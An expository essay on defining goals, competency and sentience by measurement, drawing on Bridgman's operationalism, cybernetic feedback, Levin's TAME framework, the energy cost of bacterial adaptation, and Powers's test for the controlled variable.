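# Defining Goals, Competency and Sentience by Measurable Criteria

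## Operational definitions, feedback and the three words to be defined

Some biologists, engineers and AI researchers want to define mental words such as *goal*, *competency* and *sentience* by what an experimenter can measure. In these proposals, a goal is roughly a state that a system spends energy to reach or restore, competency is how well the system gets there, and sentience is some testable form of responsiveness or feeling. The approach has roots in 1920s physics and Second World War control engineering. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has developed it furthest, and he applies the words to cells, tissues and machines as well as to animals with brains.

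*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes a typical case, the regrowth of a salamander's limb. Wherever the limb is cut, the cells rebuild what is missing and stop when the limb is complete. What could an experimenter measure to decide whether this process has a goal, how competent it is, and whether it feels anything?

To identify the goal, she could amputate one animal's limb at the wrist and another's at the shoulder, then compare the regrown limbs. They end up the same length, which suggests that growth is somehow tied to the finished shape, because a fixed amount of growth after injury would leave them different lengths. To measure competency, she could record how long regrowth takes and how often it goes wrong, then add an obstacle that the species never meets in nature. Levin and his colleagues did something like this when they produced tadpoles with the eyes,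 nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. Most still became largely normal frogs. The organs travelled along abnormal paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in about the right positions.

Feeling is harder. Lengths, times and error rates would presumably look the same whether or not anything in the stump felt like something.

Defining a goal also requires identifying what has it. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment in which we imagine moving something elsewhere in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A piece of tissue usually dies unless a surgeon reconnects it to a blood supply, so they consider tissues and organs poor candidates for having goals. They consider whole organisms good candidates and many single cells fairly good ones. By this test,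 the salamander has the goal of regrowing a limb, whereas Levin attributes that goal to the collective of cells.

### What a measurement can do for a word

An operational definition fixes a word's meaning by the procedure people use to measure or test for what the word describes. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under very high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure. He was also influenced by Einstein's relativity, which had shown that physicists did not know what they meant by "at the same time" for distant events until they said how they would check.

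Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, used length as his main example. To measure an object's length, we lay a measuring rod on it with one end of the rod at one end of the object, mark where the other end of the rod falls, slide the rod along in a straight line until its first end sits on the mark, and repeat. The length is the number of times the rod fits. Bridgman held that the word "length" means only this procedure: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations."

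To survey a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights on distant points, and calculates the remaining distances from the angles between beams of light. This is a different operation from laying rods across the land, so for Bridgman it defines a different concept, optical length as opposed to tactual length. Physicists use one word for both because the two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both are possible. Bridgman accepted this as a convenience but warned that finer measurements might one day show a difference between the two.

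The warning applies with more force to *goal*. An experimenter tests a salamander's limb by cutting it and a computer program by changing its inputs. Anyone who uses *goal* for what both tests measure should be able to show that the tests agree in cases where both can be applied, and there may be few such cases.

Psychologists took up Bridgman's idea eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger by the time since the animal's last feeding. Stanley Smith Stevens went further and said that, for the purposes of science, to experience is "to react discriminately". Philosophers later turned against the strong form of the idea, and Bridgman conceded in 1938 that he had overstated it.

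Tolman's measure of hunger, hours without food, illustrates three uses of a measurement. An experimenter might use the hours to *define* hunger, so that a rat that has gone 24 hours without food is hungry by definition. Or he might take them as *evidence* of hunger, since the rat probably feels hungry, though a sick rat might not. Or he might use them to *grade* hunger, so that 24 hours counts as more of it than 12. Tolman did not deny that hunger was a feeling. He wanted a procedure for measuring something related to that feeling, so his use is closer to evidence than to definition.

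These uses fail in different ways. If a measurement defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the measurement is valid, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies. The definition may be useless, or far from the ordinary meaning, but no experiment will refute it. If the measurement is evidence, it can mislead, and checking it requires another way to learn about the thing itself. If it is a grade, it needs a defensible scale, one that settles whether a rat after 24 hours without food is twice as hungry as a rat after 12, or only hungrier. When a laboratory reports that its cells are "sentient", it matters a great deal whether it is offering a definition, evidence or a grade.

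### The feedback loop

Most attempts to define *goal* start from the negative feedback loop, a concept from engineering. In *Homeostasis*, a review of how bodies keep their internal conditions stable, Billman (2020) divides the loop into four parts, using the heating and cooling of a room as an example. The controlled variable is the room's temperature. The sensor is a thermometer. The comparator is the thermostat, which is set to the desired temperature (the set point) and calculates the difference between it and the actual temperature. The effector is the furnace or the cooling unit.

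Suppose the set point is 20 °C and the thermostat doesn't respond to errors of half a degree or less. On a cold evening the room drops to 19.4 °C. The error of 0.6 degrees is over the limit, so the thermostat switches the furnace on. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the furnace goes off. If somebody opens a window, heat escapes faster and the furnace runs for longer. As long as the furnace is powerful enough, the thermostat can keep the room near 20 °C without any information about the window.

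Feedback is "negative" when the correction opposes the change, as when a warmer room leads to less heating. If an electrician wired the furnace backwards, the feedback would be positive. A warm room would get more heat, and the temperature would climb until something else stopped it. Billman also describes feedforward control, in which a sensor starts the furnace as soon as somebody opens the door, before the thermometer registers any change. Feedforward is quicker, but it only deals with disturbances that the designer thought to monitor.

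The loop carries a signal, while the heat comes from the fuel. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, even called considerations of energy immaterial. Some later definitions of a goal do include energy, as the effort a system makes to reach a particular state.

Anyone can read a thermostat's set point off its dial, but physiologists have to infer a body's set point from the value around which a quantity stays stable. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes this inference for blood calcium and blood glucose, two standard textbook examples. For the salamander, the set point would have to be some stored specification of a complete limb, and regrowth alone does not show where or in what form the animal stores it.

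### Purpose as an engineering term

The step from feedback to purpose came out of weapons research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They then wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces to the predictor work. The essay classifies behaviour only by what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it. It leaves out what the object is made of and how it works inside, so the same scheme covers animals and machines.

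The scheme is a series of questions, and each question after the first applies only to behaviour that got a "yes" to the previous one.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object the source of the energy in its output? | Active: a cat running | Passive: a thrown object, a bird soaring |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Random: a roulette wheel |
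| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine steering towards a moving light | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the path of its goal? | Predictive: a cat heading for where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Predictions also differ in order. The cat predicts only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

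A clock does not count as purposeful. Its motion is orderly and its maker had a purpose, but the clock itself does not move towards a final condition. A gun does not count either, since it can just as well be fired at random. The torpedo does count, because seeking a target is part of how it operates.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the second question is weak. They write that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they call their definition of purposeful behaviour "operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept anyway because people select purposes when they act voluntarily. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, but not which muscles contract or in what order.

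They are more precise on the third question, restricting *teleological* to behaviour controlled by error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state. Teleology, or explanation by purposes, had fallen into disrepute chiefly because it seemed to place a cause after its effect. Error control avoids this problem because the torpedo turns in response to its current position relative to the target, not the future collision.

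The definition also suggested an explanation for a medical symptom. If a light-seeking machine overcorrects, it swings past the light, corrects more strongly the other way, and oscillates more and more widely. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, have a similar problem when they carry a glass of water to the mouth. Their hand swings more and more until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy did not test this proposal, but it gave physiologists a hypothesis to investigate.

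The essay states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then allows for purposeful behaviour without it. The snake shows how both could be roughly true, because it needs a signal from the frog to aim but gets no correction once the strike has begun. The salamander's limb could work in the same way. Its cells might register the position of the cut once, at the start, and then follow a fixed programme of growth, and a cut at any level would still produce a proper limb. Varying the cut cannot rule this out, so an experimenter would have to interfere while the limb was growing.

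### Prediction and control as the test

Levin builds on the 1943 essay in his framework, Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, or TAME. He treats the amount of agency in a system as an empirical question, to be answered by finding which way of modelling the system gives the most efficient prediction and control. Nobody builds a better thermos flask by supposing that it knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold. But nobody can use Newton's laws to predict which way a living mouse at the top of a hill will run. An experimenter who wants a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts will succeed much sooner by training the bird than by operating on its neurons one at a time. Levin rejects a sharp line between real cognition and mere mechanism, and asks instead how much cognition a system has and what kind. He accepts that the answers depend partly on the observer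 and can change with new experiments. In *Mind Everywhere*, the latest statement of the view, Levin and Resnik (2026) hold that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools such as control theory work well for predicting and controlling a system. They therefore count a household thermostat as an agent, which many critics do not accept.

### Goal, competency and sentience

In the engineering sense, a goal is a state that a system acts to reach or restore, whether or not it consciously intends anything. The system need not succeed. Levin and Resnik say that a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts, and that an agent can pursue a goal it has no chance of reaching. An experimenter who checks only where a system ends up can therefore miss a goal that the system failed to reach, or wrongly attribute a goal to a stone because it reliably reaches the bottom of a hill.

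Competency is how well a system reaches its goals across circumstances, including new ones. It is a matter of degree, and an experimenter has to decide what the goal is before scoring it. A slow but perfect regrowth of the salamander's limb will score poorly if the experimenter assumes the cells' goal is to grow it as fast as possible, but near the top if the assumed goal is anatomical accuracy. The score also applies only to a particular kind of problem, since cells that rebuild limbs very well may be bad at everything else. Showing that a system has a goal therefore doesn't establish how competent it is, and a competency score is unreliable if the experimenter has chosen the wrong goal.

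Sentience is the capacity for felt experiences such as pain or pleasure, and neither of the other two measurements obviously captures it. Levin and Resnik say that an agent need not be conscious, or even alive to any significant degree. They set aside the hard problem, the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. They believe that experience emerges somewhere along the spectrum of intelligence but say they have no clear view of why or how. Yet they include consciousness, alongside persistence and learning, in their long list of characteristics that mark degrees of intelligence. This is awkward because an experimenter can test for persistence by blocking the system's way and seeing whether it keeps going, but their account supplies no comparable procedure for first-person experience. In his 2022 paper, Levin ties sentience closely to goal-directed activity but grants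 that only some aspects of sentience can be studied from the outside.

A researcher can define sentience as responsiveness, much as Stevens did for experience. A thermostat reacts differently to 19 °C and 21 °C, so it is sentient on the loosest version of that definition, but this doesn't help establish whether something feels pain. If the researcher keeps the ordinary meaning, behaviour is evidence of sentience rather than its definition, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else one believes about which physical systems can feel.

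## Goals as states a system spends energy to reach or restore

Any competency score depends on how *goal* is defined, so that definition comes first. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin defines goals in terms of energy. He proposes that all goal-pursuing systems share one thing, "the expenditure of energy in ways that effectively reach specific states", and that they do this despite uncertainty, limited abilities and outside interference.

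Most things drift into a different state when nothing maintains them. Coffee cools to room temperature, and a dead salamander decays. A system has to spend energy to stay out of the state it would otherwise drift into, and an experimenter can sometimes measure how much it spends.

Levin doesn't set the criterion out in parts, but it breaks into four conditions.

1. *A target state.* The system tends to end up in some particular state or narrow range of states.
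2. *A displacement.* The system is away from that state, either because something pushed it out or because it has never been there.
3. *A return.* The system gets to the target state, and does so from more than one starting point or after more than one kind of disturbance.
4. *Energy that the system itself channels.* Something in the system directs energy into the return, and the energy does not simply arrive with the disturbance.

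Rosenblueth and colleagues set a stricter energy condition for active behaviour. An object could store energy from outside, but the input could not power the output directly. Read strictly, this condition makes a house with a full oil tank active but not a house with electric heaters, since the heaters turn current from the grid straight into heat. This is an odd distinction. The word "channels" requires only that something in the house governs how much energy goes into heating, wherever the energy comes from.

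### Reaching and restoring

Replacing "reach" with "restore" makes the definition much narrower, because a system can only restore a state it has been in before. A salamander regrowing a lost limb still meets the definition, but an embryo growing its first limb and a torpedo hitting its target do not. The narrower definition also excludes a thermostat's first warming of a new house from 0 °C to 20 °C, even though the thermostat works the same way after every later cold spell.

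The definition needs "reach" because "restore" alone would exclude two of Levin's biological cases that look at least as goal-like as ordinary regrowth. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) reports that when an experimenter cuts an early embryo in half, each half develops into a normal body. Neither half has ever been a whole body, so neither is restoring one. The paper also describes a salamander's tail that surgeons grafted onto the animal's flank. The tail slowly remodelled into a limb, although that tissue had never been a limb.

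Still, "restore" has a practical advantage, because the experimenter saw the limb before she cut it off and knows what would count as getting it back. With "reach", she has to work out the target some other way, and she can easily mistake any regular end point for a goal. A fuse, for example, burns until all of it is ash, whether it is lit at either end or in the middle. It burns using its own energy, and the heat of each burning section ignites the next. A fuse can't restore anything, but if "reach" is enough, it arguably meets all four conditions, which suggests that being burnt is its goal.

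### From a marble to a limb

Five familiar objects show which conditions do the work.

| Object | Target state | Displacement | Return | Energy channelled into the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Bottom of the bowl | A push | Yes | No, it only dissipates the push |
| Thermos of coffee | None | Opening the lid | No | No |
| Candle flame | Its steady shape | A draught | Yes, once the draught stops | Doubtful |
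| Heated house | 20 °C | An open window | Yes, even with the window open | Yes |
| Regenerating limb | A complete limb | Amputation | Yes | Very probably |

The house is the clearest case because the energy is easy to calculate. Suppose it loses 200 watts for every degree the inside is warmer than the outside. Holding 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside takes 200 × 20 = 4,000 watts, or 4 kW. If an open window doubles the heat loss to 400 watts per degree, holding 20 °C takes 8 kW. With an 8 kW furnace, the thermostat runs the furnace half the time when the window is shut and all the time when it is open.

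The same house with a constant 4 kW heater and no thermostat also sits at 20 °C when the window is shut. With the window open it cools towards 10 °C, because 4,000 watts divided by 400 watts per degree is 10 degrees. When somebody shuts the window again, the house's own heater warms it back to 20 °C. An experimenter who opened the window for a minute and checked the temperature the next morning would find that both houses had recovered, so she would have to leave the window open to tell them apart.

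A marble uses no energy to stay at the bottom of the bowl. If a push takes a 5-gram marble 2 centimetres up the side, the marble gains about a thousandth of a joule. It rolls back and forth until friction has turned exactly that energy into heat, whereas the house uses 4,000 joules every second on a quiet night. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, draws a similar contrast between a woodpecker hunting for grubs and a pendulum returning to rest. He calls the difficulty of excluding systems like the pendulum the equilibrium problem, and he tries to solve it by appealing to value. The energy condition excludes marbles and pendulums without doing so.

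Levin's thermos falls further short of this definition than the marble does. It slows the coffee's heat loss, but it can't restore five degrees lost while the lid is off. It also has no target temperature, since the same thermos will keep iced tea cold.

A candle flame is a hard case for defining a goal as a state that a system spends energy to reach or restore. After a draught, the flame returns to its usual shape, and the energy for this comes from burning the candle's own wax. The flame's heat melts the wax, the wick draws it up, and the hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air from below, which gives the flame its shape. Levin and Resnik require a system to have at least persistence and plasticity before they grant it any intelligence, and they say that a thermostat has both while a lump of granite or a diamond has neither. A flame is harder to exclude than granite or diamond because it carries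 on through small gusts and takes the same shape however somebody lights it.

The flame has no set point, because it stores no specification of its proper shape and compares nothing with one. Levin writes in his 2022 paper that pursuing goals requires separate mechanisms for measuring the present state, storing set points, and driving activity that reduces the difference between them. If the criterion includes this requirement, the flame fails, but it is excluded because it lacks a stored set point rather than because of how it spends energy.

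We can also exclude the flame without looking inside it. In a steady draught, the flame stays bent, just as the house with the constant heater stays cold while the window is open. The draught may change how fast the wax burns, by bringing more air or carrying off heat, but that change need not help straighten the flame. In the house with the thermostat, the heater uses the extra 4 kW because the temperature has fallen, and the added heat pushes the temperature back up. It therefore seems best to read "channels" as requiring that a system adjust its energy use in response to the error in a way that reduces it, which excludes both the flame and the fuse.

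Levin might not want to exclude the flame, because he also says that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics. That would put a flame near the bottom of a scale. The practical test he shares with Resnik is whether goal-based tools help people predict and control a system. This test counts more clearly against treating the flame as goal-directed, because people can make a flame steadier by studying airflow and adding a glass chimney.

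An injured salamander limb regrows toward a target state, using energy from the animal's food. Levin and Resnik add that regrowing the right amount depends on information about how much of the limb is missing and how much remains, so the energy use seems to respond to how far the limb is from its target. This energy would be hard to measure because the animal uses energy for everything it does. An experimenter would have to compare injured animals with uninjured ones, then separate the energy used for regrowth from the energy used to close the wound. Physicists have come closer to measuring the energy used in a much smaller system.

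### What a bacterium pays to reset its senses

The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by sensing whether the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising or falling as it swims. Receptors on the cell detect the chemical and control the activity of a signalling pathway. If the concentration suddenly jumps, the activity drops, then climbs back to about its previous level even though the extra chemical is still there. This recovery, called adaptation, keeps the cell sensitive to further changes.

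Two enzymes reset the receptors' activity. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors and CheB removes them, at rates that depend on how active the receptors are. When activity is too low, the receptors gain tags, which raises their activity until tags are added and removed at the same rate. Engineers call this integral feedback because the correction builds up for as long as the error lasts. The set point is the activity level at which the two rates are equal, so the cell does not need to store it as a separate number. Unlike the flame, the bacterium can correct for a disturbance that persists.

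In a 2012 study in *Nature Physics*, Lan and colleagues worked out how much energy this takes. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017), which reviews their work, explains that the cell breaks down its fuel molecule, ATP, and uses the energy directly or indirectly to drive the feedback circuit. Without this energy, every reaction in the circuit would eventually run backwards as often as forwards. In Lan and colleagues' model of a minimal circuit, adaptation always dissipates energy, and the cell must keep using energy to *stay* adapted, just as the house needs its 4 kW all night even if nobody touches the window.

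They also found a relation between energy, speed and accuracy. In simplified form, it is roughly:

power ≈ C × speed × ln(ε₀ / ε)

Here ε is the error, the fraction by which the recovered activity misses the set point. The speed is the rate at which the cell adapts, and C and ε₀ are constants that depend on the circuit. Adapting twice as fast at the same accuracy therefore takes twice the power. Power rises more slowly with accuracy. At a given speed, each tenfold reduction in error adds the same amount of power. If ε₀ is 1, for example, the logarithm is 2.3 for an error of 10%, 4.6 for 1%, and 6.9 for 0.1%.

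To test the model, the researchers left bacteria in a medium with little food, so that the cells slowly ran out of energy, and tracked their adaptation with fluorescent reporters. Adaptation slowed but stayed accurate, as the model had predicted. This is good evidence that the return depends on an energy supply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the circuit's power use was estimated from theory rather than measured.

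Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that the cells adapt less precisely as the concentration of attractant increases, so their well-known accuracy holds over only part of their range. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* reports that responding to a sudden change takes about 10% of the energy the cell spends over the same time on keeping its sensing apparatus running. Levin's criterion doesn't specify whether the energy "spent to reach" a state includes this upkeep. If it does, the total is about eleven times the energy used for the response alone.

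A return of this kind doesn't always need internal energy. *Unraveling Adaptation in Eukaryotic Pathways* presents models of protocells, very simple imagined cells, that adapt to a chemical stimulus using only the energy the stimulus provides, much as the marble uses only the energy of its push. When the concentration steps up from 1 to 1.5 millimolar, the models dissipate most of the energy straight away, and the rate then falls to zero. They recover even though the stimulus persists, whereas a candle uses plenty of its own energy and still doesn't recover until the draught stops. An experimenter therefore has to check both the response and the source of the energy. The same paper finds that the bacterial circuit must consume energy to adapt with high precision.

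### The dispute of 1950

Many of the difficulties with this kind of definition came up soon after the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every part of the scheme. He noted that the essay defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object counts as behaving whenever the things around it move. He also complained that the essay never defined "correlation", and took the word in its ordinary sense of some mutual relationship between two things.

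An energy condition excludes still objects, such as a boulder in a stream, which changes its relation to the water all day but spends no energy. The looseness of "correlation" is a more serious problem. If a car runs out of petrol outside a church, it has moved under its own power and ended in a definite spatial relation to another object, yet nobody would say the church was its goal. The energy condition doesn't exclude this case, because the car spent energy getting there. The church isn't the car's goal because the car would have stopped somewhere else if it had started with more petrol or taken another road.

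Taylor also paraphrased negative feedback as control in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This wording seems to cover a marble rolling up the side of a bowl, because gravity slows it as it climbs. The 1943 wording is narrower because it covers only signals that stop the object from going beyond its goal, but an observer must already know the goal to apply it.

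Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the three original authors, replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried Taylor's criticism, their reply and his rejoinder one after another. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original essay. Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, instead of a human being, were steering it.

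This is a good reply to anyone who thinks purposeful behaviour requires a human in control, because the car swerves when the man swerves and burns the same petrol whoever or whatever is steering. It is weaker as an account of what makes behaviour purposeful. A driver who merely happens to be going the same way as the man also burns the same petrol, and on a straight road he may stay the same distance behind him. The driver knows he isn't chasing anybody without watching where the car goes, but an observer would have to wait for the man to turn a corner to find out.

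### Missing objects and states never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a further problem, now usually called the problem of the missing goal-object. On the 1943 account, a goal is a relation to some other object, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. But a cat may wait at a mousehole after the mouse has left by another exit. The cat is surely trying to catch a mouse, even though there is no mouse for it to be related to or to send it signals.

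The problem gets much smaller if a goal is a state and not an object. While a house is cold, a room at 20 °C doesn't exist either, but the thermostat works from a stored value. A salamander's missing limb sends no signals, but the stump might well hold information about what a complete limb is like. But a stored specification is part of an object's inner workings, which the 1943 scheme left out. An observer can also learn little from the amount of energy spent, since a crouching cat uses hardly any more than a resting one. Finding out whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for something else takes experiments that distinguish between candidate goals.

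A related difficulty is that a system may never reach its goal. Suppose the earlier house with the open window, which loses 400 watts per degree, has a furnace that can produce only 6 kW. The thermostat runs the furnace constantly, and the temperature settles at 15 °C. An observer who looked only at the final temperature would wrongly conclude that the house's goal was 15 °C.

Taken literally, Levin's 2022 phrase "effectively reach" would seem to exclude this house. Levin and Resnik are more lenient. They grant a goal even to an embryo that spontaneously aborts, and to a political organisation that works for a just society it may never fully bring about.

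The more lenient version seems right, but it changes what counts as evidence. An experimenter can shut the window of the house and watch the temperature rise to 20 °C, where the thermostat begins to switch the furnace off. She can't rerun a particular embryo's development, but she can look at other human embryos, many of which become children. Neither method works for the political organisation if no society has ever been fully just. People attribute the goal of a just society to the organisation because of what its members say, write and vote for, and measuring its energy use would add no evidence.

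### How much the amount of energy can tell us

The energy a system spends does not measure how strongly it holds a goal. In the house example, opening the window doubles the heating power from 4 kW to 8 kW, and insulation that halved the original heat loss would reduce it to 2 kW. The thermostat's setting stays the same in both cases, and the power changes only because the house loses heat at a different rate.

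When bacteria run short of energy, their adaptation slows down but stays accurate. Lan and colleagues derived this result from the chemistry of the circuit, without assuming any preference, so it would be the same error to conclude that the bacteria care more about accuracy than speed. Estimates like theirs use entropy production, which reflects how easily someone could tell a recording of a process from the same recording played backwards. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of adaptation in sensory systems* (2020) points out that such an estimate gives only a lower bound on the energy a system consumes. Electrical activity in neurons uses far more. The paper proposes defining adaptation by entropy production, independently of energy.

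A defender of the energy criterion can accept all of this, because Levin asks whether a system spends energy *in ways* that reach a state, which is a question about where the energy goes. To test the strength of a goal, an experimenter could make the system choose, for example by giving it too little energy to maintain two states at once and seeing which one it stops maintaining. She would still have to rule out that the system kept one state simply because it took less energy to maintain.

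Computer programs make the problem worse. If one sign is changed in the code of a chess program designed to win, so that it chooses the moves it used to rate worst, the two versions have opposite goals. Yet on the same machine they will draw about the same power for each position they examine. Moving the original program from a laptop to a server could multiply its power draw without changing its moves. This fits the view of the founders of cybernetics, as *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* held that what went round the circuit was information.

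A chess program needs electricity to reach checkmate, but a program that plays random moves needs electricity too, so power use doesn't show that checkmate is a goal. In a heated house, the energy changes the temperature that the thermostat controls, so an observer with a power meter can watch the system respond to an open window. In a computer, electricity mostly turns into heat, and the relation between that heat and the position on the board is an accident of engineering. The closest equivalent to effort is probably the number of moves or calculations the program uses, which is a measure of search rather than energy. For software, then, the energy criterion has to become a claim about what the program does when an opponent gets in its way, which a power meter can't measure.

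## Finding a system's goal by disturbing it

A power meter shows how much power a furnace uses, but not what the furnace is keeping steady. Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C through a calm winter evening. The air in the middle of the room, the air by the door, the wall behind the thermostat and the thermostat's own thermometer all stay at a constant temperature. The length of the brass curtain rail also stays constant. An observer who only watches has at least five candidates for the goal, and another week of calm weather won't rule any of them out.

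The same problem arises with the salamander. When its new limb stops growing, the limb has the right length, about the right number of cells and the right proportions, and perhaps a particular pattern of voltages. The animal might regulate only one of these, with the others as results.

Levin and Resnik write that problem-solving abilities "cannot be inferred from strictly observational data", and they don't count complicated behaviour as evidence of intelligence. An investigator has to disturb the system and see what it does. William Powers, an American control theorist, had already spent decades on a procedure for doing this when there are several candidate goals.

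### The test for the controlled variable

In one experiment in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), a practised subject held a stick and watched four cursors, short bars of light that moved up and down side by side on a screen. A computer applied a separate slow, random disturbance to each cursor, which the subject could not see directly. The stick moved all four cursors by the same amount, but the second and fourth moved in the opposite direction to the first and third. Powers asked the subject to pick one cursor and hold it still.

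He then made the task more abstract by asking subjects to choose some other aspect of the display and hold it constant, without saying which they had chosen. A subject might keep the first and fourth cursors level while both wandered up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted 16 possibilities, including the four single cursors. The subject could hold only one constant at a time, because the stick moved in only one dimension. Every movement of the stick affected all 16, so an observer could not tell from the movements alone which one the subject had chosen.

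Powers's test for the controlled variable is a way to find a system's goal. He described the steps in a mailing list post, *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995), and they are roughly as follows.

1. *Guess a variable.* It has to be an attribute and not a thing. A driver controls a car's speed or direction, but not "the car".
2. *Disturb it.* The experimenter applies an influence of known size that doesn't depend on the system.
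3. *Compute how far the variable would move without control.* This takes some knowledge of the physics of the situation.
4. *Compare this with how far it actually moves.* Powers looks for an effect at least ten times smaller than the prediction.
5. *Look for the opposing action.* Something must be cancelling the disturbance, and the experimenter has to trace it to the system she is testing.
6. *Block the sensor.* If the system needs to sense the variable in order to control it, the opposition should now stop.
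7. *Revise the guess.* She needs a new candidate if the variable moved freely at step 4, or if the opposition carried on at step 6.

In the cursor experiment, Powers could block the sensor with a strip of cardboard. When he covered the cursor that the subject was holding still, the subject lost control of it. Covering any other cursor made no difference.

The test also reveals the value of the goal, which is the state the system's actions keep returning the variable to. Maintaining that state can involve a lot of movement. Powers describes a policeman who follows a car at 75 miles per hour, ten feet behind, to make the driver pull over. As long as both cars hold their speed, the policeman might be controlling either his speed or the gap. When the driver brakes to a stop, the policeman's speed falls to zero but the gap stays at ten feet, so he was controlling the gap.

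### From 16 to 0.25

Suppose the subject is holding the second cursor still. Over a one-minute run, the disturbance alone would have given the cursor's position a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 8 square centimetres, and so would the stick's movements alone. If the subject had moved the stick without regard to the disturbance, the expected variance would be the sum of the two, 16, but the observed variance is 0.25.

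16 / 0.25 = 64

The variance is 64 times smaller than expected. The cursor's typical distance from its mean is the square root of the variance, so it is 8 times smaller, at half a centimetre instead of 4. This is only possible if the stick nearly mirrors the disturbance, and in this example their correlation is about −0.98.

Powers expressed the comparison as a stability factor. It is 0 if the behaviour doesn't affect the variable's steadiness, negative if it makes the variable steadier, and positive if it makes it less steady. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. The formula 1 − √(expected / observed) has these properties and gives 1 − 8 = −7 for the example. Uncontrolled cursors scored anywhere between −1 and +1 on short runs, but close to 0 on ten-minute runs. A fourfold reduction in variance scores −1 by the same formula, so it could easily be chance in a short experiment.

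An experimenter who looked for correlations with the subject's behaviour would probably fail to identify the cursor as what the subject controls. The controlled cursor's correlation with the stick was usually below 0.1, whereas the invisible disturbance's correlation with the stick was usually above 0.99 in size. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, imagines a bystander who can see a readout of the disturbance. She would conclude that the disturbance causes the hand movements and that the cursor, which hardly moves, has nothing to do with them. But the subject is watching the cursor and could ignore the readout.

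The same reasoning gives numerical predictions for a rat that presses a lever for food. Suppose the rat gets a pellet for every 10 presses and presses 20 times a minute, so it earns two pellets a minute. It might be controlling its rate of pressing or its rate of eating, since the two rise and fall together. The experimenter then requires 20 presses per pellet. A rat that controls its pressing will continue at 20 presses a minute and get one pellet, while a rat that controls its food will speed up to 40. If the experimenter also drops one free pellet a minute into the dish, the rat that controls its food should slow to 20 presses a minute, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop pressing.

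Powers points out that animals press faster when each piece of food requires more presses, and that they stop when free food arrives as fast as they would have earned it. This supports the idea that they control how much food they get. He also notes that on extreme schedules the effort becomes a disturbance, so the simple prediction no longer holds.

### Air temperature or temperature at the sensor

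An experimenter can test the thermostat in the same way by placing a small lamp next to it that keeps the sensor 3 °C warmer than the room air. If the thermostat controls the air temperature, the room will stay at 20 °C and the sensor will warm to 23 °C. If it controls the temperature at the sensor, the sensor will stay at 20 °C and the room will cool to 17 °C.

In an ordinary house the room cools. If it is 0 °C outside and the house loses 200 watts per degree, the heating it needs drops from 4 kW to 3.4 kW, ignoring the few watts from the lamp. This agrees with Powers's general rule, "What is controlled is what is sensed." The people who bought the thermostat wanted warm air, but it controls the temperature at one spot on the wall. They may never notice the difference unless the sun shines on that spot.

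The lamp test isn't enough, because it can only distinguish between candidates that somebody has thought of. In many older thermostats, the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it warms. The lamp changes both the strip's temperature and its bend, so the experimenter would have to push the strip with a finger to find out which one the device controls. Some candidates can't be separated, such as the temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit, but it doesn't matter which of those we choose.

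The last part of the test, blocking the sensor, excludes systems that are stable without detecting anything. For example, if a steady breeze blows on a marble in a bowl, the slope of the bowl opposes the breeze and the marble moves much less than it would on a flat table. The marble might well pass the first four steps, and a generous experimenter could trace the opposing force to the marble and bowl together. But it fails the last part because there is no sensor to block.

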